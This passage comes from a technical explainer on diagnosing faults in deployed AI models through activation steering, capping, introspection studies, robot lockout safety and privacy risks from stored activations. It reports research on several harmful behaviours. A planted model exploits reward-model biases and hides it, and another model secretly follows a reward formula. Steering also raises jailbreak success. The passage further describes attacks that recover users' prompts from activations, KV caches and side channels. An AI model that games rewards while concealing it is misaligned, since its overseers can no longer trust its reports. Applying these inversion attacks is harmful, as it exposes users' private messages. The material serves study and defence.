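| Steering with *a* = 50 | 58 | 50 | 115.3 |
| Patching in a vector of equal length, 26 degrees away | Depends on the other run | 45 | 100 |

The distance the vector moves is a better guide to the risk than its new length. Steering with *a* = 50 makes the vector only 15% longer but moves it by half its original length, possibly to a point the model never reaches in ordinary use. Patching can move the vector almost as far, but to an activation the model has computed.

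To compare strengths across layers and models, Raj divides the length of the added vector by the average length of the residual-stream vectors at that layer. Here the ratio would be about 0.5. Many papers report only a raw coefficient, so a coefficient of 2 in one paper may be a larger relative change than a coefficient of 5 in another.

### Telling a cause from a side effect

If the false promises stop after ablation, the component was necessary for them. If steering a healthy session along **v** produces false promises, adding the component is enough to cause them. Patching can narrow down the fault's location. If replacing one activation in a faulty session with its counterpart from a healthy session removes the fault, the fault depended on the difference between the sessions at that layer and token.

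A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the model may reach the same answer another way or the engineer may have chosen the wrong layer. Even a successful intervention doesn't show where the behavior originates. Pushing along **v** can suppress promises that arise elsewhere, just as OpenAI's change to the system prompt reduced flattery that came from the weights.

The engineer also has to check whether any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. The usual control is to add a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. In a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, a random direction is almost perpendicular to **v**, so a random push of length 50 typically has a component along **v** of only about 50/√4,096, or 0.8. If this push also stops the false promises, the steering result doesn't support the diagnosis.

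Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts, because a change in one direction may affect it strongly while a change in another barely affects it. Raj therefore adds two stricter controls. One is a vector calculated after shuffling the labels on the examples, and the other changes the model's output probabilities on unrelated text as much as the steering vector does. The real steering vectors changed the intended behaviour substantially more than any of the controls did.

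Another useful control is a run with the steering strength set to zero. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) always takes the most probable token, so differences between steered replies come only from the strength. Its zero-strength run shows how much the copy's replies differ from those of the original serving stack. Without this control, an engineer could mistake a difference in rounding or software for an effect of steering.

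An NLA lets engineers specify an intervention in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 while it was writing a rhyming couplet about a rabbit. The NLA's description at the end of the first line suggested that the model was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They then steered with the difference **Δ** at that one token:

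**h**′ = **h** + α‖**h**‖ **Δ**/‖**Δ**‖

Here α is the size of the push relative to the length of **h**. When α was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, that it may extend over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may capture it imperfectly.

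The couplet is also weak evidence that the NLA had found a plan, because a vector made from text about mice might just make the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers took the description of a token at the end of the formula and changed "reward" to "penalty". They then steered the model with the difference between the vectors made from the original and edited descriptions. The model gave odd numbers much more often, the effect was larger than with a random vector, and all the replies were still numbers. Because the edit changed only what the description said about the reward, the result supports the diagnosis that the reward formula was influencing the answer.

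### How damage grows with the size of the change

Any model will write nonsense if it is steered strongly enough. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers steered Qwen3.5-27B in each of its first 16 layers and had a judge score the coherence of 313 answers from 0 to 100. At strength 1, all 313 answers scored above 50, but only one showed the harmful behaviour the researchers were trying to induce. Only 63 answers scored above 50 at strength 3, and only four did at strength 5.

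Other experiments show the same general pattern on different scales. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models to judge an argument by its logic, regardless of whether its conclusion was believable. The models stayed largely fluent at steering strengths of 0.4 to 0.6 but became less fluent from 0.8. Their performance on factual questions fell sharply, which makes sense because the steering suppressed the meaning of the text.

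*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compares steering with asking for the same behaviour in the prompt. Average coherence was 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. Steering matched or beat prompting at inducing personality traits, but did much worse at imitating public figures, which requires knowledge. An engineer who wants a small change in behaviour should therefore try the system prompt first, even though a successful prompt reveals less about the cause.

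Much recent work on personality traits builds on *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues. Their method calculates a direction for a trait such as sycophancy from the model's answers under opposing system prompts. Engineers can use this direction to suppress the trait or to notice when further training has strengthened it. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues tested the side effects of such vectors on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Both amplifying and suppressing a trait reduced coherence, but with amplification the decline was earlier and steeper. This is somewhat reassuring because suppression is the more common repair, although suppressing a trait too strongly still damaged the text.

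They suspect that steering the residual stream does damage because the stream carries everything the model has computed so far, and the steering vector inevitably contains some unrelated noise. When they steered only three attention heads in one layer, they could still amplify the traits, and the model lost much less coherence. This supports their explanation, at least for style and personality in models of this size.

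### Why ordinary benchmarks miss the damage

Izawa and colleagues also measured scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For five of the six traits, these scores fell by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths that made the model's free-form text incoherent. A multiple-choice answer takes only one token, whereas in a long reply each damaged token becomes part of the input for the next. Scores on a test of instruction following declined somewhat, but only after the free-form text had become incoherent.

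Steering can also weaken a model's safety training while barely changing its benchmark scores. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that accuracy on MMLU and a trivia test typically changed by less than 5%, while jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) succeeded more often. An engineer who steers the refund chatbot to be less eager to please could also make it more willing to help with something dangerous, and a knowledge test wouldn't reveal this.

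Raj looked for the steering that changes behaviour most within a fixed loss of ability. Raj tested four models of 7 to 8 billion weights on seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. For each model and behaviour, Raj chose the layer where steering changed the behaviour most, then the strength that changed it most without lowering the score on any of three benchmarks by more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj then tested these fixed settings on new questions.

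| Permitted loss on each benchmark | Settings that passed on new questions |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 76.8% |

A setting passed if, after allowing for statistical uncertainty, it changed the behaviour in the intended direction and kept the loss within the limit. On a benchmark of 1,500 questions, one point is only 15 answers, so chance probably explains some of the failures at the strictest limit. On new questions, settings changed the behaviour as intended much more reliably than they kept the loss within the limit. An engineer who tunes an intervention until it just passes the capability tests should therefore expect it to fail fairly often on a fresh set. Even settings that passed could reduce abilities that the three benchmarks didn't cover.

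Steering by rotation is meant to reduce the damage by turning the activation within a chosen plane instead of adding a vector to it. According to *Angular Steering* (2025), most models kept their benchmark scores at every angle, but Qwen2.5 3B lost accuracy between 160 and 280 degrees. Benchmarks reveal little about coherence, so these results alone don't establish that rotation is safe.

### Capping a model's drift from its usual character

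Steering pushes every activation by the same amount, including normal ones, while capping changes an activation only when one of its components leaves a chosen range. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used capping on models that had drifted away from the character of a helpful assistant.

In "The Assistant Axis", researchers asked models to play 275 roles, such as a ghost, a jester or a lawyer, and recorded the activations. They defined the axis as a model's average activation in its default character minus its average across the roles it fully played. Models stayed near the assistant end of the axis in conversations about coding, but moved away from it in conversations with emotionally distressed users or about the model's own awareness. As they moved away, harmful replies became more likely.

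Because low values were the problem, their cap is a floor, τ, instead of a ceiling:

**h**′ = **h** − min(**h** · **v** − τ, 0)**v**

If the component is 8 and the floor is 10, the formula adds 2, and the length of the example vector rises from 100 to 100.2. Capping a single layer had little effect, so the researchers capped eight of the 64 layers in Qwen3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They set the floor, τ, at the 25th percentile of components recorded over 912,000 replies, some in the default character and others in roles.

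With capping, harmful replies to jailbreaks that assign the model a role fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so roughly a quarter to a third of them would still work with it. The researchers chose the layers and the threshold by comparing results on these same tests, and Raj's experiment suggests that results chosen this way may be slightly worse on new questions.

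The researchers replayed several harmful conversations with the same user messages and the cap on. In one, a simulated user had become attached to Llama and wanted to leave the world behind, and the uncapped model encouraged this. With the cap, it recognised the user's distress and suggested contact with other people. Changing the model's state along one direction was enough to prevent the harmful reply, which is good evidence that the drift contributed to it. However, the users in these tests were simulated, and the researchers did not test reasoning models or the largest commercial models.

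A cap leaves ordinary replies largely unchanged only if normal activations already lie on the permitted side of the threshold. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) calculated the axis for Qwen3 32B in 31 languages. When the threshold was calibrated on English, the model's average default state lay above it only in English. The cap would therefore alter ordinary replies in the other 30 languages, most of all in those with little text on the web. The researchers did not measure how this would affect the quality of the replies.

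A similar error occurred in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). One method in the paper steers a token towards honesty only if its activation falls on the dishonest side of a boundary. On Llama 3.3 70B, neutral text also fell on that side, so the method steered harmless requests too, and the MMLU score dropped by 16 points. The method largely preserved the model's abilities when it steered towards compassion. Before using a threshold, engineers should therefore check how much healthy traffic falls on the wrong side of it, separately for each language they serve.

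### A few numbers that matter a great deal

A model depends on some numbers far more than on others, so the size of a change doesn't fully determine the damage. In 2024, *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* described a handful of activations that can be 100,000 times as large as the rest and hardly vary with the input. Setting them to zero ruined the model's output, but setting them to their average values did almost no harm, so the model seems to use them as constants. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, from the same year, found that removing a single weight can leave a model unable to write meaningful text.

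An engineer who zeroes numbers one at a time to find a fault may hit one that the whole model relies on. The reply then breaks down, and the engineer could wrongly conclude that the number was involved in the fault. Replacing a number with its average is usually a safer test than zeroing it, because the average preserves any constant part of the number's value.

More recent work has found that small parts of a model can also strongly influence its behavior. Examples include the three heads that Izawa and colleagues identified and the direction for refusing requests. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) removed the refusal direction from Gemma 3 27B, and the altered model lost coherence at steering strengths above 2, whereas the standard setting for the ordinary model was 4. Two interventions that do little harm separately can therefore damage a model when combined, so engineers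 need to test a new patch together with every other active patch.

### Whether a model notices the change

If a model can detect that someone has altered its activations, its reply may partly be a reaction to the alteration, which would make the reply a poor test of the diagnosis. Anthropic studied whether models can detect such changes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, published in October 2025 with a shorter summary, *Signs of introspection in large language models*.

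The researchers told Claude that they might inject a "thought" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In some trials they steered the model with a vector for a word such as "bread". At the layer and strength that worked best, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models reported one, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Claude's correct answers often came before it had written anything about the concept, so it couldn't have worked those answers out from its own text.

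Random vectors were harder to detect. The model detected none until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the usual strength, and at that length it detected only 9 in 100. This matters for the control experiments above because a random vector may disturb a model less than a meaningful one of equal length.

The model also did much worse without an explanation of the experiment. When the researchers only asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injection. An engineer who steers a customer session doesn't ask even that question, so detection probably had little effect on such tests with these models. But Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, performed best, so newer models may notice more.

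One objection is that the injected vector may just make the model more likely to answer "yes". Anthropic checked this with unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. But *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B with control questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater?" and concluded that a general bias towards "yes" makes the yes-or-no test unreliable in small models.

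*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* examined the same objection in Gemma 3 27B by swapping parts of the injected vectors. The detection rate for concepts the model usually detected was 66.1%. It fell to 39.0% when the researchers replaced the component along the direction that best separated detectable from undetectable concepts, and to 44.4% when they replaced everything else. Detection therefore depended on several directions, so a single direction for "yes" can't fully explain it.

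Training affects how readily a model reports an injection. At a lower strength, Gemma detected 10.8% of injections with no false alarms. After the researchers removed the refusal direction, it detected 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose to 7.3%. They suspect that safety training teaches models to deny having thoughts, which also stops them from reporting changes they could detect. Noticing a change is easier than identifying it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that models could report an anomaly and still name the wrong concept.

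Developers can also train models to detect steering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models to do this in *Steering Awareness*. Before training, the models detected between 0% and 8.1% of injections. After training, the best model detected 95.5% of injected concepts that were not in its training data, and none of the models raised a false alarm on unaltered inputs. However, the models recognised only vectors similar to those used in training, and missed random directions completely.

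Detection did not help the models resist steering. When five of the models were steered towards wrong answers, the steering succeeded more often after the training than before it. For Gemma 2 9B, the success rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. Before the training, strong steering often produced garbled text, which didn't count as the intended wrong answer. The trained models remained fluent and gave that answer instead. Noticing an intervention doesn't currently seem to let a model undo its effects, but it could still change how the model behaves, as recognising a test can.

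### A safe way to test and deploy an intervention

Engineers should first test the intervention on a copy that serves no customers and controls no machinery. They can replay the faulty session up to the point where the reply went wrong, apply the intervention and let the copy continue. Because sampling varies, they need many continuations at each intervention strength, and the same number at strength zero and with random vectors of equal length. They should begin at a low strength and stop increasing it once the fault becomes clearly rarer, since going higher mostly adds risk.

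A person or a separate model should read the chatbot's replies to judge whether the fault has gone. The original probe isn't a suitable test, because if its direction overlaps with **v**, steering lowers its score directly, even if the chatbot promises just as many refunds as before.

The engineers next test the intervention for side effects. They fix the layer and strength in advance and use questions that played no part in choosing either. The tests should include long free-form answers, because multiple-choice tests miss a loss of coherence. They should also include dangerous requests the model ought to refuse, harmless requests it ought to answer, and every language the service supports. If the intervention fails, the engineers can change it, but they need fresh questions for the next attempt.

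Engineers can apply an intervention that passes testing to a small random share of live traffic, which is technically simple if the server supports it. According to Ko and colleagues, IBM's vLLM Hook reads the steering vector, layers and strength from a configuration file, and the operator can override them for each request. Engineers should also check that the hook changes only the selected requests in each batch.

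The trial has to be large enough to show a difference. If 1% of requests are faulty and the intervention halves that rate, 5,000 ordinary requests should contain about 50 faults and 5,000 steered ones about 25. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. If reviewers find no garbled replies to 3,000 steered requests, the true rate is probably below 0.1%. Rarer damage will appear only after a wider release, so monitoring has to continue.

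The operator also needs a way to switch the intervention off immediately, without restarting the server, as the hooks by Blum and colleagues allow. But switching off a hook doesn't undo its earlier effects on a session, which remain in the KV cache. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that models could still detect an injected concept when the steering had stopped before they wrote their answer. To remove these effects, the server has to discard the cache and recompute it from the text. If the text contains garbled or misleading replies from the steered period, the operator may have to end the session.

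### Live intervention, rollback or retraining

An intervention that removes a fault on a copy can also be used to repair the running model. Speed is a good argument for such live patches, because the fault would otherwise continue until retraining is finished. Ko and colleagues make a weaker argument, that operators need live patches because taking a model out of service to retrain it would severely disrupt the people who depend on it. This overstates the disruption, since a company can retrain on other machines while the old version keeps running and then replace it gradually.

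| Repair | How soon it can work | Whom it affects | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live intervention | From the next request, if the hook is in place | Only the requests the operator selects | The fault remains in the weights, and the patch can harm coherence or refusals |
| Rollback | About a day for ChatGPT in April 2025 | Everyone who uses that version | It also removes the new version's improvements |
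| Retraining | After new training and testing | Everyone who uses the new version | It can create new faults |

Rollback is usually the safest choice if an earlier version worked well, because that version has already served real users. It also doesn't require a correct diagnosis. It doesn't help if every earlier version had the same fault, or if customers have come to depend on something that only the new version can do.

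Retraining changes the weights, so it can remove the fault, and it often works slightly better than steering. In *Abstract Activation Spaces*, Qwen2.5 7B scored 95.0% on English logic problems with steering and 98.6% after further training, on a measure that penalises relying on how believable a conclusion is. Gemma 2 9B scored 98.3% with steering and 98.8% after further training. In widely used languages other than English, Qwen scored slightly higher with steering. Prompting the models to reason step by step worked much worse than either method.

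Further training can also do more harm than moderate steering. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained Gemma 2 9B to detect steering, its score on a mathematics test fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, even though half of the training data was ordinary instructions meant to preserve its abilities. After training for the same task, Qwen2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1%, without any steering. A retrained model therefore needs the same tests of coherence, ability and refusal as a steered one. The operator also can't undo the retraining for a single request.

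When a fault is urgent and there is no good earlier version to restore, a live intervention on the affected requests can reduce the harm while developers find the cause and retrain the model. It is less suitable as a permanent repair because a steering vector, like a probe, can stop working after a model update, so the operator has to test it again each time. A patch that hides the symptom can also make finding the cause seem less urgent, as Anthropic's December 2024 workaround did with the top-k bug.

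## Risks to people from inspection

A failed intervention on a chatbot produces a bad reply, but on a robot it can produce a bad movement when an engineer may be within reach of the arm. Inspection can also harm people who are nowhere near the machine, because activations can reveal what users wrote and an intruder can use the same hooks as the engineers.

### Robot accidents during maintenance

OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, cites studies in Sweden and Japan in its technical manual which found that many robot accidents happen outside normal operation, for example during programming, testing and repair. Workers are often within the robot's reach at these times. An older OSHA guideline adds inspection to the list. That guideline cites the 1986 US robot standard and describes the studies as recent, so they cover machines of that era. OSHA's summaries give no accident rates. The pattern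 is still plausible for newer robots, because people looking for a fault often have to get closer to the machine than people using it.

The manual describes a worker who cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The cleaned sensor signaled the robot to continue, and it resumed its program and hit the worker. In another case, someone accidentally tripped the power switch while a colleague was servicing an assembly robot, and the arm struck the colleague's hand. OSHA's *Robotics*, a page of safety references, cites a case published in 1984 in which a robot pinned a worker against a steel safety pole after the worker entered its range to do maintenance.

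The usual protection is lockout, in which a technician cuts off the robot's energy, locks the switch in the off position and tags it, so that nobody can turn the robot on while someone is working on it. OSHA refers employers to the federal rule on hazardous energy, 29 CFR 1910.147. Switching off the electricity may not be enough, because springs, capacitors and pressurised cylinders store energy, and an arm can drop when it loses hydraulic pressure.

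### Inspecting a controller that has to stay on

Locking out a robot's power before an inspection can destroy evidence of a fault. If a neural network controls the robot, cutting the power erases its activations and anything else in working memory, and a fault that took hours to develop may not return after a restart. Leaving the power on preserves the evidence, but the robot could still injure the people inspecting it.

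Engineers can often avoid this conflict because reading activations doesn't require anyone to stand near the arm. They can copy the internal state over a network from outside the safety fence and lock out the robot afterwards. If the computer and the motors have separate power supplies, they can lock out only the motors and leave the computer running. However, the arm then doesn't move when commanded, so the neural network receives different sensor readings and the fault may disappear. Engineers can avoid this by replaying the recorded camera images and sensor readings through a copy of the neural network.

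Sometimes a technician has to work beside a robot with the power on. OSHA says the robot should be in manual mode during this work, which limits its speed to 250 millimetres per second. The technician holds an enabling device, typically a three-position switch, and the robot can move only while the switch is in the middle position. Letting go or squeezing harder stops the robot. Manual mode has its own hazards because some safeguards that work in automatic mode may be inactive.

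Another option is a monitored stop, which holds the robot still while its motors stay powered. If the robot moves, the system stops it immediately. This suits inspecting a running controller, but OSHA notes that the robot may restart by itself once the sensors detect nobody in the area. A technician the sensors miss could be in danger, so a monitored stop can't replace lockout for someone reaching into the machine.

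### The 2025 robot standard

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) is the new edition of its first part, which covers the robot itself, while the second part covers the robot in its workplace. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by Matthias Umbreit, who sits on standards committees for robotics, lists these safety functions from the second part:

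| Safety function | When the standard requires it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Always | Stops all hazardous functions |
| Protective stop | Always | Stops the hazardous functions that the protective devices control |
| Reduced speed | Always | Limits speed to a set value of at most 250 mm/s |
| Enabling function | Under certain conditions | Triggers a protective stop |

An engineer should check which manual mode a robot is in, because ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* also provides for a manual high-speed mode. The operator chooses the mode with a selector that locks in each position, or with a substitute such as an access code.

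Many robots in use predate these rules. Nelson Shea (2025), who chaired the working group on the standard, writes in *Warning! Explicit Content* that the first part of the standard now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from a few in 2011, and that every manufacturer has gaps to close. Nelson Shea expects ISO to withdraw the old edition in spring 2027. In the European Union, manufacturers who follow the new edition have been able to presume since 7 September 2026 that they meet the corresponding legal requirements. The US version is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. The standard covers workplaces that exclude the public, so it doesn't apply to surgical robots or robots in people's homes, although ANSI notes that its principles can be used there.

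Inspection software can undermine these protections if it slows a stop command. A delay of 0.2 seconds lets the arm travel another 50 millimetres at 250 millimetres per second, or another 400 millimetres at two metres per second, which is possible in automatic mode. The stop functions should therefore bypass the neural network and its hooks. OSHA also suggests monitoring checksums, short codes that change when someone alters the safety settings. Engineers can compare the checksums before and after an inspection to catch accidental changes to the limits.

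Some robots use vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements. Engineers can add a steering vector to such a model's activations as they would in a chatbot, but control runs with random vectors are more dangerous on a robot because they may cause an unpredicted movement, where a chatbot may only produce odd text. Engineers should therefore run the experiment first in simulation, then with the motors locked out, and only then on the moving robot, at reduced speed and with nobody inside the fence.

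### Recovering a message from activations

Activations look like meaningless numbers, so an operator might treat a collection of them as anonymous. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, show why this is a mistake. They prove that a standard transformer almost surely gives different prompts different activations. If **r**(*s*) is the final vector at the last token of prompt *s*, then for any other prompt *s*′:

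*D*(θ) = ‖**r**(*s*) − **r**(*s*′)‖² > 0

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and *D* is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of them. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that randomly chosen weights have no chance of landing in it. The researchers rule out the first possibility by constructing one example of weights for which *D* is not zero. They then show that a finite number of ordinary training steps won't move the weights into the thin set.

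The proof assumes exact numbers, but computers round, so two prompts could still have the same activations in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about five billion pairs of prompts on several models and found no such case. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, far above their threshold of 0.000001 for counting two vectors as identical. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no identical pairs in Llama 3 or Qwen models either, even with activations rounded to 8 bits.

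Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers the text. It can work one token at a time because each activation depends only on its own token and the earlier ones. SipIt tries a candidate for the first token, computes the resulting activation on a copy of the model and compares it with the stored one. When they match, it keeps that token and moves on to the next. It uses gradients to choose promising candidates, which is faster than trying them at random. On Llama 3.1 8B, it tried an average of 0.21% of the vocabulary per token, or about 270 candidates.

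| Model | Test prompts | Exact recovery | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100 prompts of 20 tokens | 100% | 28 seconds |
| Mistral 7B, with 4-bit weights | 50 prompts of 10 tokens | 100% | 112 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with 4-bit weights | 50 prompts of 10 tokens | 100% | 549 seconds |

The test prompts were short. At the same speed per token, an average ShareGPT exchange of 760 tokens would take nearly 12 hours on Llama 3.1 8B with the single GPU used in the tests. This is too slow to read millions of conversations, but fast enough to read those of one chosen person.

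SipIt needs the model's weights and the activations of every token at one layer. Anyone can download the weights of an open model. Keeping the weights private offers some protection against outsiders but none against staff with access to them. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes SipIt as working from the last token's activation alone, but Nikolaou and colleagues did not test this in the original experiments. They say that recovery from one vector is possible in principle and leave an efficient method to future work. Saving only the last prompt token's activation, which engineers may do anyway to store less data, therefore makes recovery harder but does not make the data anonymous.

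Adding noise to the activations is not an easy remedy. SipIt is guaranteed to work as long as the noise shifts each activation by less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. If they are 0.6 apart, for example, it works with any shift below 0.3. Larger shifts might stop it, but they could also hide the differences that the engineers want to study.

Later papers refine the claim without removing the risk. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that language models are not invertible in the strict mathematical sense, since an artificial input can produce nearly the same output as the original without resembling it. This does little to protect users, because an attacker can restrict the search to sequences of real tokens. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) agrees that there is one correct input and says the difficulty is computing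 it efficiently. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the argument to a model's output probabilities, with the same caveat about rounding. An operator who saves the full set of probabilities for each token should therefore protect that data too.

### Disguised and partial records

The KV cache can also reveal a conversation. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) cites work showing that a company holding the cache can recover the prompt from a single layer. According to the review *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), the same researchers proposed a defence called KV-Cloak, which scrambles the cache reversibly, and reported that attackers could then recover only random noise.

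*When Shuffling Fails* (2026) describes an attack that defeated this defence. In tests on KV-Cloak with 3,000 real chatbot prompts and eleven models, the attack recovered all the tokens, though not their order. A program then reordered the tokens, producing texts very close in meaning to the originals, with an average similarity of 0.947 out of a maximum of 1. The attack also worked on caches from a running vLLM server. Scrambled activations therefore need the same access controls as the originals.

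Recording only a few neurons doesn't guarantee privacy either. In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) reconstructed prompts and replies almost completely from 100 neurons in the first layer, knowing only whether each neuron was active for each token. Seventeen yes-or-no values are enough to identify one token in a vocabulary of 128,000, so 100 neurons can supply enough information even if many are redundant. The reconstruction also used a language model to predict likely next words. The short fingerprints that Karvonen and colleagues use to check a server's calculations might leak text in a similar way, so operators should protect them like activations unless tests show they are harmless.

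Jo and colleagues obtained this information through a side channel, a physical or timing trace that a computation leaves behind. They observed which parts of memory the server used, even though the model was running in a confidential virtual machine, which is meant to keep its data secret even from the computer's owner. The attack works only if the attacker controls that computer and has the base model's weights, and the server uses a method that skips inactive neurons. It slowed the model by 3.7% to 7.2%, about as much as a well-designed hook, so an operator might not notice.

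Ordinary customers can use other side channels. If users share a KV cache, a request may finish faster when someone else has recently sent the same text. *CachePrune* (2026) describes how an attacker can use these timing differences to reconstruct another user's prompt piece by piece. Keeping each user's cache separate prevents this, but the server becomes slower because it reuses less of its earlier work.

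Activations can reveal more about a user than the user's message does. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 guessed that a user writing in English was a Russian speaker, and descriptions of its activations contained this guess, which may have been wrong. An engineer who reads such a description learns what the model has inferred about a person, who cannot see or correct the inference.

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that stored activations should fall under the same data-protection duties as the prompts, but they cite no ruling to that effect. The regulator they discuss, Hamburg's data protection commissioner, argued in 2024 that a language model's weights are not personal data. That opinion concerned what weights retain from training, not activations computed from a customer's message. Until regulators settle the question, it is more cautious to treat activations and prompts alike. A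 company that promises to delete a conversation should delete its activations too, and the privacy controls that slowed Anthropic's search for faults in 2025 should also apply to engineers who want to read activations.

### Hooks as a way in for attackers

A hook on a live server can reach the activations of every user in a batch. Someone who steals an engineer's password could use the hook to collect private messages and, if it can also modify activations, to change the replies. In the system by Desai and colleagues, the same wrapper around a layer copies activations and adds steering vectors. This is convenient for research, but a company that installs such a wrapper has to add its own controls if some engineers should only be able to read activations.

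Secret changes to activations are hard to notice because the prompt and the weights stay the same. *HijackKV* (2026) describes two earlier attacks of this kind, one that flips bits in the stored values and another that overwrites part of the KV cache with material on a different topic. Both require deep access to the server, which a hook with write permission could provide. Someone reading the conversation afterwards would see a normal question and a strange answer. Comparing the server's recorded probabilities with those from a clean copy could reveal the tampering.

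An operator of an inference engine such as vLLM can limit the damage by dividing access into separate permissions:

| Permission | Main danger | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| See a probe's score | The score reveals that someone discussed a sensitive subject | Hide the user's identity until an alarm needs investigation |
| Copy activations from selected requests | An engineer or thief reconstructs the messages | Approve each investigation separately and encrypt the copies |
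| Copy activations from all requests | One stolen password exposes every user | Grant access only for a short, fixed period |
| Change activations on a separate copy | The copy still processes a private conversation | Apply the same rules as for reading, and keep the copy off the live network |
| Change activations on the live server | Someone secretly alters replies | Require a second person's approval and let the permission expire |

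The permissions give little protection if engineers can load their own code into the server, because that code could do anything the server can. It is safer to offer a short list of fixed operations, such as copying one layer for a given request number. The switchable hooks by Blum and colleagues suit this approach because the operator chooses them when the server starts. With IBM's vLLM Hook, the operator has to protect the configuration file that holds the steering settings and reject requests from ordinary customers that try to override those settings.

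The server should also log who used a hook, when, why, and on which requests and layers. For an intervention, it should record the vector and its strength so that investigators can later repeat the change. The log shouldn't contain the activations themselves, because storing them would create another collection of private data. It should be kept on a system that the engineers using the hooks can't edit, because otherwise an intruder with their passwords could erase the evidence.

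Short retention limits how much a thief can take. If a company records 10,000 conversations a day and deletes the activations after a week, a thief finds at most 70,000 conversations. If it keeps them for 90 days, the number rises to 900,000.

Companies that keep the text need to store the original activations only when a replay can't reproduce a fault. Even then, they need to store them only for the affected requests and only until engineers finish the diagnosis.

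## How often inspection from inside finds the real cause

Inspection takes time and carries risks, so an operator needs to know how often it finds the cause of a fault. Anthropic's diagnoses of Claude Opus 4.6 show that inspection from inside can work, but published successes don't show how often it does, because a company has little reason to publish the searches that found nothing. Even a convincing diagnosis may be wrong, since nobody knows the true cause of a natural fault for certain.

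Researchers can avoid both problems by planting a fault, in tests called auditing games. One group trains a model to misbehave in a particular way, and investigators who don't know what the fault is try to find it. Some investigators have tools for reading activations, while others get the same time and the same access to the model's replies but not those tools. The difference between their success rates is the benefit of internal access. Auditing games cover only faults in the weights, so their results don't apply to faults like the three serving bugs of 2025, which Anthropic's engineers traced without reading activations.

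### Finding a hidden motive

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic held an auditing game in which human teams examined the version of Claude that exploits supposed biases in its scoring system. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, this model first learned from invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases, such as favoring chocolate in recipes and disfavoring advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so.

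*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the motive, helped by techniques that included looking at active SAE features. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, since three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. Internal access also wasn't the only reason for success. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier successes with this model depended crucially on access to its training data, which contained the invented documents.

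In a repeat of the game, the investigator was an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was chosen because it didn't know about the original game. The agent could always talk to the target, and in different runs it could also use NLAs, SAEs or a search of the training data. It won if its report established that the target knew it was exploiting documented biases.

Anthropic reports that agents without access to training data succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other internal tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the reply, and found descriptions that mentioned known biases in the scoring system.

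The NLA therefore raised the success rate at least fourfold, but the agent still failed in at least 85% of runs. Repeating the audit helps only partly. If each run has an independent 12% chance of success, ten runs have a 72% chance of producing at least one correct report. But on average about nine of the ten reports would be wrong, and an operator investigating a real fault would have to test them all to find out which, if any, was right.

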